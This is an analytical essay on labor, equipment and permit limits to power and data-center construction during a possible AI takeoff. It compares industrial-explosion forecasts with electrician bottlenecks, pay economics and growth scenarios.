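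Clean Energy Associates also found defects in battery systems it inspected at factories: 26% had fire detection or suppression defects, and 18% had cooling defects. But inspectors at a factory can send a faulty unit back to the production line before it ships.

Energizing new sites later gives beginners more time to work before the equipment they're installing is live. Unexpected contact with live parts caused 28% of electrical deaths in electrical occupations between 2011 and 2024, and contact with other live equipment nearby caused another 16%. Many of those deaths happened during maintenance or renovation, so energizing new sites later would prevent only some of them. Temporary power supplies and nearby lines would also remain dangerous.

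Developers often want to start up one data hall while crews are still building the next. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) recommends checking workers' qualifications when construction and commissioning overlap, and assigning someone to communicate each change. A developer could also keep beginners in halls with no connection to the live system, and let only qualified workers enter the others. This would avoid delaying the whole site, but it would require separate power supplies and enough work in the unfinished halls to keep the beginners busy.

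## How fast could power construction grow during an AI takeoff?

With an emergency effort, American builders could perhaps triple their yearly output of data centers and power infrastructure within three years, if they could get enough turbines, transformers and permits. A tenfold increase would probably take about ten years, unless robots learned to do most electrical installation. Forecasts of an industrial explosion are much higher, largely because they assume robots will do most of this work.

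### The industrial explosion argument

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, because better instructions don't require new machines. They estimate that this stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, firms would run three times as well, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. These factors multiply to twelve, which they round to ten.

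The first two factors come from existing differences in productivity. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are unsure how large the gains would be.

In the next stage, robots build more robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that self-replicating robots could double in about a year at first. One of their methods is based on American factories, which produce about half the value of their own buildings and machines each year. At that rate, factories could copy themselves in two years, and better management by AI might cut this to one.

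Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the doubling time for robots from how long one would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that did the work of six laborers, each earning $40,000 a year, would pay for itself in five months. Because new factories take longer to build, Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would reduce labor costs. But elsewhere in the same appendix, they conclude that early doublings would take "a few years". After three years, there would be eight times as many robots if they doubled every year, but only twice as many if doubling took three years.

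In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar growth rate from government tables of what each American industry buys from the others. Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate robots. A fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could then double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

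Getting to that point would take longer, because today's economy makes few of the machines needed. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then double again in two more. The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity, so doubling that in four years would mean adding 325 gigawatts a year. At 4.7 to 6 person-years per megawatt, this would employ 1.5 to 2 million people, about twice the number of electricians in the country. Running existing plants for more hours would reduce the new capacity needed, but Binder's forecast still depends on robots doing most of the site work.

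Binder argues that incomplete automation would not stop this growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works only if the freed workers can do the remaining task. A former accountant can't readily test protection relays, so if people still had to do that testing, output could grow only as fast as the number of qualified testers.

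The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, but it is harder to say when that could happen. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that AI systems able to sustain themselves without people are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never exist.

### The tenfold estimate applied to electricians

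The gains from AI direction look much smaller for electrical construction. The estimates in the third column are rough and assume that most contractors adopt the new methods.

| Source of growth | Davidson and Hadshar | Electrical construction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2× | 1.2× | Metalworkers were 21% faster with augmented reality |
| Better-run firms | 3× | 1.5× | Vogtle's crews spent 1.66 hours for each budgeted hour |
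| More workers | 2× | 1.2× | Supervision limits the number of trainees |
| Combined | 12× | 2.2× | |

Better management is the most promising of the three. AI could check drawings, order materials and prepare work packages, and contractors could adopt it quickly because these tasks require no license or physical work. Some badly run sites could gain far more than 1.5 times, but many contractors already avoid the worst of Vogtle's problems.

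The figure for more workers is low because teaching them takes up electricians' time. Even adding 530,000 trainees, as in the earlier example of one apprentice per qualified electrician, would raise the trade's capacity by only 19% at first if each trainee worked half as fast as an electrician and took up 20% of an electrician's day.

### The scarcest trade

Even if the average worker became much more productive, a project would still have to wait for whichever trade was in shortest supply. In a simple model, each trade can support a certain number of gigawatts a year:

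gigawatts supported = L × p / h

L is the number of workers in the trade, p is their productivity compared with today, and h is the number of person-years of their work that each gigawatt takes today. Total output is the lowest result among the trades. In this example, only the 900 person-years for electricians comes from a published estimate.

| Trade | Workers available | Person-years per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year |
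|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 9,000 | 900 | 10 |
| Pipefitters | 7,200 | 600 | 12 |
| Testers | 400 | 50 | 8 |

The testers limit output to 8 gigawatts. Hiring another 9,000 electricians would not raise output, while hiring 100 testers would raise it to 10 gigawatts, at which point electricians would also become a limit. The model is too strict over several years, because some electricians can retrain as testers, but it is more realistic over a few months.

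By the same reasoning, the gains from factories and robots are limited. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of site work. Factories take on 40 of those hours, robots cut another 30 to 10, and the last 30 stay the same. The site then needs 40 hours, so each site worker produces 2.5 times as much. Even if the robots were infinitely fast, or factories took on their share too, the last 30 hours would remain, so each worker could produce at most 3.3 times as much.

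Making the last 30 hours 1.5 times faster would save 10 hours, as many as perfect robots would, so it would also raise the gain to 3.3. Modest help with wiring and testing can therefore save as much time as a huge improvement in robots that lift panels.

The example is optimistic about robots, which do very little electrical installation today. Without them, moving 40% of the hours to factories would multiply output per site worker by 1.7. The factories would also need workers. At the Denver hospital's ratio of 0.8 factory hours per site hour replaced, they would need 32 hours of labor to replace 40 hours on site. Counting factory workers, the full example, including robots, would multiply total output per person by only 1.4.

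### What higher pay can buy

CSIS estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center needs 900 person-years of electrical work. Paying each electrician an extra $200,000 a year, which would roughly quadruple the median electrician's pay, would cost $180 million. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that such a data center costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computer hardware, so the raise would add 0.4% to the cost. It would add 1.1% if the electrical work took the 2,500 person-years suggested by Meta's site in Louisiana. Giving the same raise to every worker in CSIS's estimate would add 2.3%.

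The extra revenue from finishing a few days earlier could pay for the electricians' raise. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt per year, while Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a range of $9 billion to $25 billion from public disclosures. SemiAnalysis has also reported prices of up to $50 billion for large amounts of computing available at short notice.

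If the owner has already paid for servers that are sitting idle, lost revenue is a reasonable measure of what a delay costs. If the developer can put off buying the servers, lost profit is a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a 1-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year. Subtracting that from SemiAnalysis's lower revenue range would leave a profit of $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

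| Yearly value of 1 gigawatt | Days of earlier opening that would repay $180 million |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion (profit) | 19 to 44 |
| $10 billion to $12 billion (revenue, SemiAnalysis) | 5 to 7 |
| $9 billion to $25 billion (revenue, Modo Energy) | 3 to 7 |
| $50 billion (highest price, SemiAnalysis) | About 1 |

Binder expects investors in an industrial explosion to outbid everyone else for construction workers, so developers are unlikely to lack the money to hire electricians. But in the short run, higher pay mostly moves electricians from one project to another.

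**Electricians from other construction.** Goldman Sachs expects American data centers' power demand to rise from 41 gigawatts in 2026 to 66 gigawatts in 2027, according to Shale Magazine. Building 25 gigawatts of data centers in a year would take 22,500 electricians by CSIS's estimate, or 62,500 by the Louisiana one. That is 3% to 8% of the trade, not counting the electricians needed to build the power supply. Building ten times as much in a year with today's methods would take 27% to 76% of the trade.

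About 550,000 electricians work for electrical contractors. If very high pay drew a tenth of them to data centers, those 55,000 could wire 22 to 61 gigawatts a year. That shift seems possible within a year or two, though it would delay many homes, shops and hospitals. Moving a third or more would probably require government orders about which projects come first, or a slump in other construction.

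CSIS argues that the country cannot meet its needs "by reallocating the existing workforce", because people in one skilled trade can't easily do another's work. This objection is weaker for electricians moving from other electrical work, though those who wire houses would need training on larger equipment. Distance is a more practical problem. According to IBEW, the union local near Meta's Louisiana site has 500 members, and nearly all of them are already working. Most of the site's electricians would therefore have to come from elsewhere.

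If AI displaced millions of office workers, it would be easy to find applicants for electrical apprenticeships but harder to train and supervise them. Many would be reluctant to accept an apprentice's pay or physically demanding work. Quartz points out that people who start an apprenticeship now may qualify just as the busiest phase of data center construction ends. During an AI takeoff, applicants would also have to guess whether robots would soon take the job.

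A developer could reduce that risk by guaranteeing several years' pay. Jobs as helpers or factory assemblers would suit many displaced workers better than a full apprenticeship, but wouldn't increase the number of people who can test a substation.

### Equipment, permits and labor

Many people in the industry think electricity supply limits data centers before labor does. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune (2026) that access to power was among the top five bottlenecks and probably the biggest. Rabobank calls power the "single binding constraint" on whether a data center earns revenue, and says heavy-duty gas turbines take three to seven years. But Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Fortune (2026) that the electrician shortage had become "a leading barrier".

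Both can be right, because they may be describing different stages of a project. Suppose a gas plant's turbine arrives four years after the order. Crews need 18 months to prepare the site and another 18 months after delivery to install and test everything, so the plant opens after 66 months. Doubling the crews on the early work wouldn't bring the opening forward, because the site is already ready before the turbine arrives. Halving the installation and testing time would save nine months. If the turbine arrived after one year instead, the site wouldn't be ready for it, and labor would determine the whole 36-month schedule.

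Developers can avoid the longest waits by using smaller equipment. Fuel cells can arrive in 90 days, according to Rabobank, and SemiAnalysis reports that xAI built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in four months with the help of truck-mounted turbines and engines. Building a power plant on site also avoids some of the wait for a grid connection, but the plant then needs electricians in the same place, and often at the same time, as the data center.

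Factories can also expand quickly when demand is strong enough. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. The synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing to full scale, even with government money. If turbine and transformer makers expanded at anything like those rates, field labor would probably become the main limit within a few years.

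| Period | Likely main limits | What could ease them |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Permits, grid connections, late equipment orders, local labor | On-site power, higher pay, traveling crews |
| Years 1 to 3 | Large turbines and transformers, commissioning specialists | Factory expansion, smaller generators, early training |
| Years 3 to 10 | Field labor, along with land and permits | Prefabrication, new journeymen, capable robots |

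### Human and organizational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to ask how to speed up trials, not as proof that AI will change little. Comparable constraints in power construction include license requirements, permits, outage approvals and the signature needed before energization. Governments and utilities could change all of these, but each change would take time and some would increase the risk of accidents.

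Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects building to move to places with looser rules. SemiAnalysis provides some support for this, reporting that developers are planning on-site power for data centers of more than 5 gigawatts in Texas, where permits for gas plants are easier to get. The argument about delay is less helpful for estimating the first few years of a takeoff. If utilities took three years to accept a new way of testing substations, the limit would last all three years.

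### Growth over one, three and ten years

The table compares yearly construction output with today's, assuming that equipment and permits keep up and that every trade grows at the same pace. With slow change, the number of workers on power projects rises 10% a year and output per worker rises 3%. In an emergency effort, that workforce grows by 30% in the first year, doubles by the third and quadruples by the tenth. Output per worker rises to 1.1 times today's level in the first year, 1.5 times by the third and 2.5 times by the tenth.

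| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 1.1× | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| Emergency effort | 1.4× | 3× | 10× |
| Emergency effort, with output doubling every two years after capable robots arrive in year 3 | 1.4× | 3× | 34× |

If output doubled every year after the robots arrived, it would reach about 380 times today's level by year 10. Data center construction would grow from 25 gigawatts a year to 9,600, more than seven times the country's entire generating capacity. Land, fuel or demand would limit growth long before then.

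Even without robots, the emergency effort would need a much larger share of electricians. Quadrupling the workforce that builds 25 gigawatts of data centers a year would take 90,000 to 250,000 electricians, or 11% to 30% of today's total. New journeymen could fill some of these jobs by year 10, but only if employers expanded apprenticeships near the start of the effort.

If robots could do electrical work, a shortage of robots probably wouldn't limit construction for long. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could reach at least 1.5 million a year by the end of 2030, nearly twice the number of American electricians. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting car plants could be faster. The production estimate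 assumes that humanoids can already do most manual tasks, but no humanoid has yet shown that it can reliably wire a relay panel.
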